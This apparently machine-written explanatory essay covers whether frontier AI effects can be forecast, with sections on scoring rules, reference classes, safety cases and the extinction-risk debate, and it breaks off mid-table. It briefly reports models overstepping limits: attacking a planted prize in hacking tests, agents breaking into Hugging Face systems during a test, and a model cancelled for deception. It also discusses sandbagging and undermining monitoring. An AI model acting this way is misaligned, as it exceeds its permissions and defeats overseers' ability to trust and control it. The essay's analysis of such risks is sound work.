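# Can the effects of frontier AI systems be predicted?

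## What is being predicted and how a forecast is judged

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models by using computers to adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts text well and, later, does well at tasks the developer rewards. Developers do not write the model's responses in advance, and they learn much of what a new model does by trying it. They must decide whether to release it, and governments whether to regulate it, before most of its effects have happened, so both rely on forecasts, written or unwritten.

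### Why the weights do not show what a model will do

A language model is a long calculation. The computer turns a text into numbers, combines them layer by layer with the model's stored numbers, called weights, and arrives at a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights start out random. During training, the computer compares the model's prediction with the text that really followed, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have brought the prediction closer, and shifts each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this many times on a very large body of text. Later stages of training work in much the same way, except that the computer adjusts the weights to raise a score for good responses instead of to match a text.

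Training a neural network produces a file of weights. Its owner can copy the file, run it again under identical conditions and print any weight in it. In that respect a neural network is easier to inspect than a brain or a thunderstorm. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that mathematics and code specify these networks entirely, whereas physicists always have to worry about the gap between their equations and the physical system. But the weights are hard to interpret. In an ordinary banking program, a programmer can find the line that blocks withdrawals above a limit and tell from that line what will happen to any withdrawal. A network with millions or even trillions of weights has no such line. Each weight contributes to a great many unrelated responses, and whatever produces a refusal or a lie is spread across layers of nested functions. Interpretability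 researchers try to recover readable structure from the weights, so far with partial success.

Developers therefore run the model and observe what it does. But they can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs that users will eventually supply, and a test score holds for inputs that resemble the test. Nguyen describes a well-known case in which image classifiers recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. Those classifiers would have scored well on a test set that mostly showed cows in pastures.

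A simulation can miss rare failures because it includes too few conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, reports a clear test result that is weak evidence of how the model behaves in other settings. OpenAI's testers gave the model very hard hacking exercises and planted a second prize in the surrounding test equipment, where it had no legitimate reason to look. The predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the planted prize in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never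 did. OpenAI warned that this does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, since the test covered two planted services in one unusual kind of task. In a broader simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra still drew flags for serious misbehaviour, though about 53% fewer than Sol.

### Capability, behaviour and effects on society

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes the prediction of AI outcomes as a separate research field. It covers targets that range from a system's answer to a single query to the direction of the whole AI field years ahead. Public debate mostly concerns three of these targets, and people often switch between them without saying so.

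One thing forecasters try to predict is capability, or what the next model will be able to do. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes 80% of the time. The research organisation METR measures it on software tasks. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster (someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments) 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

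A forecaster who knows that a model can write abuse still doesn't know whether it will do so in one conversation in a hundred or one in a million. Forecasting behaviour therefore means predicting a misbehaviour rate, the share of a model's conversations or tasks in which a defined unwanted behaviour occurs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives one such estimate, made before the model's release in April 2026. OpenAI expected its automated labelling to mark about 0.056% of the model's conversation turns, or 56 in 100,000, as potential harassment if no other safeguard intervened. A matching forecasting question would be whether the same labelling marked more than 0.1% of the ChatGPT turns that GPT-5.5 produced between 1 May and 31 July 2026. This question has a definite answer, but only OpenAI has the traffic needed to find it.

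Forecasts can also be about how using a model affects society. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives a modest example, a software company that wants to know how many work hours a new AI assistant will save over six months. Adding dates and a comparison makes this a question that can be settled: between 1 January and 30 June 2027, will programmers at a named firm who are randomly assigned the assistant spend at least 10% fewer hours on a fixed list of tasks than colleagues who are not? The comparison group is needed because hours can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Larger questions are harder to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel where AI would stand in 2040 on a scale of technological importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% probability to a level comparable to electricity, 24% to one comparable to agriculture and 11%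 to one comparable to the rise of humans. The year is definite, but the level can't be measured directly, so someone will have to judge it.

Skill at predicting one thing, such as benchmark scores, may not carry over to another, such as social consequences. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast from a survey about 2025 was roughly right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

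Much of the work in forecasting is wording the question. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) cites the forecaster Misha Yagudin, who knew of at least five ways to make "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence) precise enough to forecast. Making a question precise takes a lot of effort, but if it stays vague, forecasters answer slightly different questions without anyone noticing. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question is decided by whether more than half the panel agrees that a system meeting a written definition exists. This procedure is definite, but it makes the forecast partly a prediction of how the panel will vote. The institute's post also gives a different definition of AGI in a footnote.

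Forecasts of measured quantities have a different problem, because the measuring method can change before the forecast is judged. The Manifold prediction market question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* concerns an index of model capability published by the research institute Epoch AI. It is settled using Epoch's latest official figures as of 31 December. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the person who settles the question may adjust the figures or declare the question ambiguous.

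A loose prediction can sometimes be given a test after it is made. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes to count Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously cannot do any of several listed things, including fully or almost fully automating AI research. Redwood expects the prediction to prove false by this test, but concedes that the public may not learn the result right away if AI companies keep their strongest systems internal.

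### Scoring a probability forecast

Many forecasts consist of a single number. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks, was 88% for the end of 2025, and the result was 81%. The forecast was seven points too high, but the median alone does not show whether 81% would have surprised the forecasters.

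A probability forecast assigns a probability to an outcome, or spreads probability over several. On one Manifold question, for example, traders at one point gave 29% to an index score between 170 and 175, 21% to the band just below, and smaller probabilities to other scores. No single result can show that a forecast of 29% was wrong, so forecasters have to be judged on many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 20% of the events given a 20% probability happen. Checking calibration takes more data than people tend to expect. Over 20 questions, true rates of 70% and 60% are hard to tell apart, because they yield 14 and 12 successes on average and chance alone moves either count by about 2.

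Calibration is also not enough. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days can say 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated and of no use to anyone with an umbrella. Scoring rules deal with this by grading each forecast against what happened. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the stated probability of yes, and let *o* be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if no. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)². The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. Suppose that someone answers five questions:

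| Question | Forecast of yes | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| B | 70% | yes | 0.090 | 0.357 |
| C | 60% | no | 0.360 | 0.916 |
| D | 20% | no | 0.040 | 0.223 |
| E | 2% | yes | 0.960 | 3.912 |
| **Average** | | | **0.292** | **1.103** |

This forecaster did worse than someone who answered 50% to every question, which would have earned a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.693. Question E is the reason, since without it the forecaster's averages fall to 0.125 and 0.400. The two rules treat such a miss differently. If the forecaster had given E only 0.1%, the average Brier score would have risen from 0.292 to 0.300, because the score on a single question cannot exceed 1. The average log score would have risen from 1.10 to 1.70. The log score has no upper limit, and it is infinite if an event happens after the forecaster gave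 it a probability of zero. The choice of rule therefore matters a good deal for questions about very unlikely and very harmful events.

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and reports a probability of *q* expects a Brier score of 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*². This score is smallest at *q* = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.25.

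### Uncertainty that knowledge removes and uncertainty that stays

Better information cannot lower the 0.21 in that example if the event really is a matter of chance. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who knows this probability exactly still averages a Brier score of 0.21 and a log score of 0.61. Statisticians call the uncertainty that remains aleatoric, and the uncertainty that more knowledge would remove epistemic.

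Raw scores from different subjects are hard to compare because subjects vary in how much is knowable and how much is luck. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares sports with the mostly geopolitical questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Prediction markets beat a flat 50% forecast by 0.04 Brier points in sports, while professional forecasters beat it by 0.13 on Metaculus. Sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams even, which leaves much of the result to luck. The essay suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may be the opposite kind of question, almost entirely knowable to someone who understood both AI and economics well enough.

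That may be too generous, because the answer also depends on what legislatures, voters and firms choose to do over 25 years, and it is unclear whether even a perfect economist could predict those choices. Nobody has the knowledge now, and a question that is answerable in principle can still be as uncertain for today's forecaster as a coin toss.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines unpredictability relative to a predictor, as the lowest expected score (lower is better) that any predictor from a given family can reach within a given budget. In its illustration, six self-driving systems have the same average performance, 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads, and a simple formula based only on how winding the road is predicts its failures well. Two others fail in a pattern that neither winding roads nor fog explains. A passenger can therefore plan around the failures of only some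 of these cars.

Running a frontier model on a known input, with the random draws held fixed, shows what its reply will be. Before release, however, the developer does not know which inputs people will send or what tools and data they will connect to the model, and could not learn this from knowing more about the weights.

### What makes a forecast instrumented

An instrumented forecast has four parts: a measurement, a stated rule for getting from the measurement to the forecast, a later check against what happened, and an error known from many earlier checks. Weather forecasting is a good example. Stations, balloons and satellites measure pressure, temperature, humidity and wind. A computer then uses the equations for moving air to calculate how those values will change. It repeats the calculation many times from slightly different starting points, because the measurements are imperfect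 and small differences grow. If 35 of 50 runs produce rain, the raw forecast is a 70% chance of rain, which forecasters then correct for the model's past bias. The next day, a rain gauge shows whether it rained. After years of these checks, a weather service knows how accurate its forecasts are for the next day and how much less accurate they are for the next week. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the United States Weather Bureau, proposed the Brier score in 1950 for this kind of checking.

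Meteorologists also check whether a forecasting method beats a trivial one. The usual baseline is the persistence forecast, which assumes the next value will equal the last one observed. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score at the outset was 72%, according to Epoch AI, and the final score was 81%. A persistence forecast would have missed by nine points, compared with seven for the median forecaster.

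A few forecasts about AI have all four parts. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used automated graders to measure the rate of misbehaviour in simulated conversations, and took that rate as their forecast. After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates, though the worst miss for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. An expert's considered probability estimate can be just as accurate, but its error is unknown until someone has scored a series of similar forecasts by the same person or method.

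Forecasters can use very different rules to make a prediction. A reference-class prediction starts from a set of past cases that the forecaster considers similar to the present one, called the reference class, and uses the share of them in which the outcome occurred, called the base rate. For example, a person can forecast rain for 7 October from the share of past 7 Octobers that were wet, without knowing how rain forms. A mechanistic prediction follows from an account of how the system works and doesn't require a count of similar cases. Examples include the computed path of a storm and an engineer's calculation that a new bridge will fail under a load that no bridge has yet carried.

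## The argument that neither developers nor their critics have a tested forecast

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They reason that a forecaster can defend a probability to a doubter in only three ways: by pointing to past cases, by deducing it from a theory, or by asking the doubter to trust the forecaster's judgement. They argue that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

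Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to academic forecasts of extinction, and they accept that companies may find such forecasts useful. But a government has to explain its restrictions to the people who bear them. They hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stopped developers from publishing their models' weights, for example, many companies would lose something they value today because of a harm that officials could not show to be likely.

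### Past cases, theory and judgement

A car insurer predicts accidents from the records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that changing which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by only about 20%. The choice of comparable cases matters more for political events. In 2015, a forecaster wondering whether Greece would leave the eurozone could have compared it to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these involved a machine more capable than its makers, so they provide very little evidence about whether people will build one or lose control of it.

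A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid is known to have destroyed a civilisation, but people have observed thousands of small impacts. Researchers can work out how the frequency of impacts falls with size and extend the pattern to impacts too rare for anyone to have seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests then help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because the system is purely physical. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computing a human-level system would need, which assumes it would need about as much as a brain. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

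Forecasters are left with judgement, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

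Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions does not justify trusting a forecast that comes without reasons. They point out that nobody would believe an alien landing was imminent just because someone good at predicting elections said so. They add that ordinary scoring barely detects whether a forecaster exaggerates very rare risks.

The argument is strong against anyone who presents 3% as a finding, but it is no reason to prefer a lower number. The forecasts differ so widely that many of them must be wrong, but the spread doesn't show whether they are too high or too low.

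### Whether the argument also counts against reassurance

If nobody can justify an estimate of 10% for the chance of extinction, nobody can justify an estimate of 0.01% either. Any estimate of the chance of extinction is also an estimate of the chance of survival, because the two add up to one. Someone who is confident that AI will not cause a catastrophe therefore also needs past cases, a theory or a forecasting record to support that confidence.

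Narayanan and Kapoor discuss at length why forecasters may exaggerate the risk. For example, people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They mention in a footnote that forecasters may also underestimate the risk, but set this aside because it is high estimates that people use to justify restrictions. They write that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric", but this is a view about who must justify a policy and has no bearing on which estimates are accurate.

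They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This is a forecast about a risk they consider impossible to estimate. In a comment on their blog, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to backfire if the uncertainty is so great. He thought the uncertainty left open whether governments should restrict AI.

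This section extends the original argument by applying the same test to developers, to critics who expect catastrophe and to sceptics who expect ordinary change, though Englander hints at this extension in the comment. It also drops the exemption for companies. A company may use whatever forecast it likes when only its own money is at stake, but releasing a frontier model puts at risk people who had no say in the decision.

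### Developers who rate the risk as very low

In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, also rated the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

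Nobody can compute a Brier score for a probability described as "very low", because one reader may take it to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that figure is about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic.

Anthropic does have evidence for its ratings. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) bases its judgement about sabotage on two main claims. The first is about what to expect before testing a model, given experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates and the difficulty researchers have in producing coherently or subtly misaligned models for study. The second is about what Anthropic found when it assessed the model's alignment. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the earlier models are a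 reference class and the account of training incentives is a theory. Anthropic then has to use judgement to combine these with the test results.

This is better evidence than anyone has about extinction by 2100, because the earlier models exist and people have used them heavily. But most were less capable than the model under assessment, and none caused a catastrophe, so they provide no cases of the outcome being forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence of safety while capabilities keep rising. Three years without a catastrophe do little to distinguish an annual risk of 1% from one of 0.01%, since they are 97% likely in the first case and 99.97% likely in the second.

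Anthropic bases some of its assessments on comparison with an earlier model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model's capabilities did not exceed those of Anthropic's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, noted that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had already rated as very low, and that tests had revealed no new worrying alignment properties. This is a reasonable way to avoid starting from scratch each time, but if Anthropic misjudged Fable 5, it has probably misjudged Opus 5 too.

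The comparison also requires some measure of overall capability, and different measures can give conflicting results. Mowshowitz gives an example in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his commentary on the company's August report. An unreleased Anthropic model scored only 1.5 points above its predecessor on a general capability index, roughly a month of progress, but much higher on a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the model's capability.

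OpenAI has measured how far off its past forecasts were for some common kinds of misbehaviour, but not for rare and severe failures or for kinds of failure that its tests do not cover. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that staff using a model built for long tasks ran into new failures that its pre-release tests had missed. The company suspended access and built new tests from what it had learned. Those tests should catch the same failures, but nobody knows how many other kinds of failure remain.

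### Safety cases

Developers could present their judgements in a form that outsiders can examine more easily. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends the safety case, a report in which a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to use in a particular context. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also includes the context in its definition. A safety case for a model that answers questions would therefore not cover the same model with access to a company's computers.

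*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer might make that its system is safe. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that its control measures are strong enough to prevent one. If neither is true, the developer can argue that the system is trustworthy even though it could do great harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the advice of other AI systems that have proved credible.

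Inability is the easiest of these to test, because testers can give the model dangerous tasks and see whether it fails, though this works only if the model is trying. In its sketches of hypothetical safety cases, Anthropic describes a point at which developers can no longer rule out that a model can cause a catastrophe, deliberately do badly on capability tests, or undermine monitoring. Developers would then have to rely on control or trustworthiness. Testers can attack the control measures and count how often they hold. Trustworthiness is harder to test, because calling a model trustworthy means predicting what it will do in situations the testers did not think of.

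In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines do not cover a model's later use inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

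The review procedure is the most promising part for a forecaster. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case and separately assesses the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can then each veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

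If both teams gave a probability for a defined event, such as a model reaching the live internet during the run, OpenAI could score them afterwards. After several dozen runs, it would know whether the safety case or the dissent tended to be more accurate. This would be a track record, but only for incidents common enough to occur in that many runs. Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

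### Critics who expect catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known critics of AI development, are nearly certain that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who rejects their near-certainty but still thinks people are much more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident. Statisticians can calculate the risk of a car accident from a long record of deaths. No such record exists for misaligned superintelligence, and if it did kill everyone, nobody would be alive to check the prediction.

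Critics also make claims about what will happen along the way, and some of these could be scored to build a track record. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found more deception than in its predecessor, Mowshowitz predicted that this sort of thing would keep happening. One could test this by asking forecasters how likely it is that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google will publicly cancel another planned release in 2027 because of how the model behaved in tests. A critic who answered 90% and a sceptic who answered 30% would receive very different scores.

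Mowshowitz also argues that alignment techniques are improving more slowly than capabilities, so risk is rising. A simple test would be whether serious misbehaviour becomes more common with each new model. OpenAI's results so far are mixed: GPT-6 Astra drew fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, but GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse than GPT-6 Astra. A critic could reply that a more capable model is more dangerous even if it misbehaves less often. That may well be true, but then the misbehaviour rate no longer tests the claim, and the critic needs to propose another test.

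Even a good record on such questions would support the catastrophe forecast only weakly, because a person who expects developers to keep finding and repairing faults would also predict more cancelled releases. Useful questions are those the two sides answer differently, and these can be hard to find. Precise questions also tend to measure something other than what people care about. Narayanan and Kapoor mention one on Metaculus, where more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast, but the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think is weak evidence of whether AI could even replace workers.

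### Sceptics who expect ordinary change

Forecasts of slow change have more past cases behind them. Electricity and computers took decades to transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI to follow a similar course. These cases justify the forecast only if AI resembles electricity in the ways that matter. Critics deny that it does, because electricity never did research or pursued goals. A sceptic who starts from the history of electricity without defending the comparison is assuming the point in dispute.

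Sceptics can test their forecasts in the short run more easily than critics can. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend forecasts of economic effects and studies of how people do their jobs with and without AI. If sceptics keep predicting such results correctly, they deserve more trust about the next few years. But several years of slow change would not settle the long-term dispute, because some critics also expect slow change until AI systems can do most AI research. To make that dispute testable, a sceptic would have to state how much AI research could be automated without progress speeding up markedly.

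Some reassurance about AI rests on a theory about incentives. In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that AI companies already have enough incentive to build safely, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The theory is plausible, because companies lose customers when their products misbehave. If it is right, the rate of serious incidents per million tasks should fall as companies learn, but outsiders can't check this yet. OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour that month but warned that they did not indicate how often such behaviour occurred, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

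### Whether untested probabilities are still useful

Defenders of forecasting reply that a number is useful even when nobody can show that it is accurate, because the alternative is usually a vaguer claim about the same thing. Suppose one person gives catastrophe a 10% chance and another gives it 0.01%, but they agree that a certain warning sign would be ten times more likely if catastrophe were coming than if it were not. By Bayes' rule, seeing the sign should raise the first estimate to about 53% and the second to about 0.1%. Stating their estimates as numbers lets them calculate how far apart they would remain after seeing the sign, which they could not do if they had said only "a serious risk" and "negligible".

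Probabilities also make it harder for forecasters to misstate afterwards what they predicted. By 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure reached 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. Anyone can look up those numbers, whereas a commentator who had called an invasion "possible" could claim to have been right whether or not it happened.

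Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this. They do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they want forecasters to keep publishing them and to explain how they reached them. The invasion question also had a deadline about a year away, which is why the forecasts could be checked against the outcome. A probability of extinction by 2100 clarifies a disagreement but does not give a government a reason to believe either side.

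In *Powerless Predictions*, Leicht makes the bolder argument that AI policy groups should each bet on one specific prediction, such as early job losses, and build their alliances and proposals around it. Opportunities to change policy are brief, so a group prepared for the right one has a large advantage. The predictions need only be better than those of rival groups, and if one group guesses wrong, others will have made different bets.

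This may be good advice for an advocacy group, whose failure would be tolerable, but a government can't spread its risk across many governments in the same way. Leicht's own examples also cast some doubt on the advantage. By his account, AI safety advocates in 2023 and 2024 failed to anticipate growing political polarisation and the commercial interests that turned governments against them. He thinks they ignored good predictions available at the time, but he does not score those predictions.

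### Who must justify a decision

When no forecast is reliable, decisions about restricting AI may depend on who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. OpenAI puts it on people who want to go ahead when it comes to fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their successors without people. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as opposing this "unless and until it can be done safely". According to Mowshowitz, Florida's attorney general has gone much further and asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its safeguards.

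The usual case for precaution is that the stakes are too high to wait for proof. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive warrants urgent research and precautionary measures. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask where the 1% comes from, and a defender of precaution would ask how anyone can be confident that the chance is lower. Neither side has a tested forecast, so the argument depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof.

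Whether a precaution is worthwhile also depends on its cost. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk. Spending $1 billion on it is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%, and spending $100 billion only if the probability is above 10%. People with very different estimates of the probability can therefore agree on cheap precautions, but whether expensive ones are worthwhile depends on the actual probability, which nobody can establish.

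Even this calculation includes a second forecast, of how much the precaution would help. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, a restriction isn't worth imposing at any probability of catastrophe. Malcolm Sharpe, another commenter on AI Snake Oil, points out that a single probability of doom leaves out the effect of precautions. One can estimate the risk from asteroids if people do nothing, but AI has no clear equivalent, because companies work on making their models controllable as part of making them useful.

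Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Englander would add that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Some measures probably meet both conditions, such as common procedures for reporting incidents and secure channels for warning the operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI included these two measures in its September proposals for international standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Such measures build resilience, society's ability to notice and absorb failures that nobody predicted, but they would do little against a failure too large or too fast to absorb.

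Releasing a model in stages lets a developer gather evidence before the stakes become too high. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Each stage tests the forecast made at the previous one, so the developer can build a record of its errors. This works best for failures that appear early and do limited damage. A model might behave well among a few thousand employees and fail only among hundreds of millions of users. The early stages also carry risks. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

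Someone also has to decide whether a model has passed. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's proposal that CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, should test the most capable models and recommend changes but should not approve or block their release. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. They did not say how anyone would enforce this. They would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calculates its published perplexity figures with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

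## Predicting from past cases and base rates

People often misjudge how long their work will take because they ignore how long similar work took in the past. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes a study in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it on average. When the researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline, so they had the information for an accurate forecast and didn't use it. In another study, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week early, while people who made no such plans expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished about three days early, so thinking about the details had made the forecasts worse.

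A forecaster who uses past cases starts from the base rate and adjusts it for anything unusual about the present case. Suppose a company wants to know whether its next software product will be more than a month late. It has released 100 products, 30 of them that late, so the base rate is 30%. But the new product has failed an internal review. Of the 30 late products, 18 failed this review, as did 14 of the other 70. Failure was therefore three times as common among the late products (60%) as among the others (20%). The company multiplies the odds of lateness, 30 to 70, by three and gets 90 to 70, or a probability of about 56%.

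The company could have reached the same answer by counting only the 32 products that failed the review, 18 of which were late. Adjusting a base rate with data amounts to choosing a narrower reference class. Forecasters often lack such data and have to guess how far to adjust.

### Why no rule picks the right class

The company could narrow the class further, to products of the same size or products by the same team, and each choice might give a different probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and John Venn discussed it in the nineteenth century. Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But narrowing a class leaves fewer cases in it. A class that matches the present case in every respect contains only that case, whose outcome nobody knows yet. The forecaster has to stop narrowing before then, and Reichenbach's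 rule doesn't show when there are too few cases for reliable statistics.

The rule also fails when a case belongs to two classes and neither contains the other. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 sixty-year-old runners die within ten years, as do 40% of 1,000 sixty-year-olds with a certain heart defect, and that ten people are in both groups. All ten could die, or none of them, and both percentages would be the same. A runner with the defect therefore can't work out her own risk from the two percentages, and ten people are too few to give a reliable rate for runners with the defect.

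Many philosophers thought this was a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that other accounts face it as well, including those that define probability as a degree of belief. The versions that escape it constrain belief so little that they give no guidance. Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The chance of death given running and the chance of death given the defect are then different quantities, so they don't conflict. He concedes that this leaves open which one the runner should act on.

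Insurers are in a better position because they make many predictions. If an insurer's estimates for runners with the defect prove too low, it can raise them for the next such customers. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone predicting many cases at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. The first general AI will arrive at most once, so a forecaster who chooses the wrong class for it won't have a later case in which to correct the mistake.

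### Six reference classes for an AI catastrophe

One response is to use many classes and see how much they disagree. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, did this for superhuman AGI. He was looking for a prior, meaning a probability to start from before considering specific arguments about AI. He used six broad classes, five of which gave estimates of the chance of human extinction. The sixth, governments and corporations, gave only an estimate of how much of the world's resources AI might come to control. His fifty-year figures for extinction were as follows:

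| Reference class | What he counted or estimated | Range | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that died out | 0–67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance of extinction from asteroids, supernovae, engineered disease and the like | 0–0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance of extinction, given that none has occurred | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
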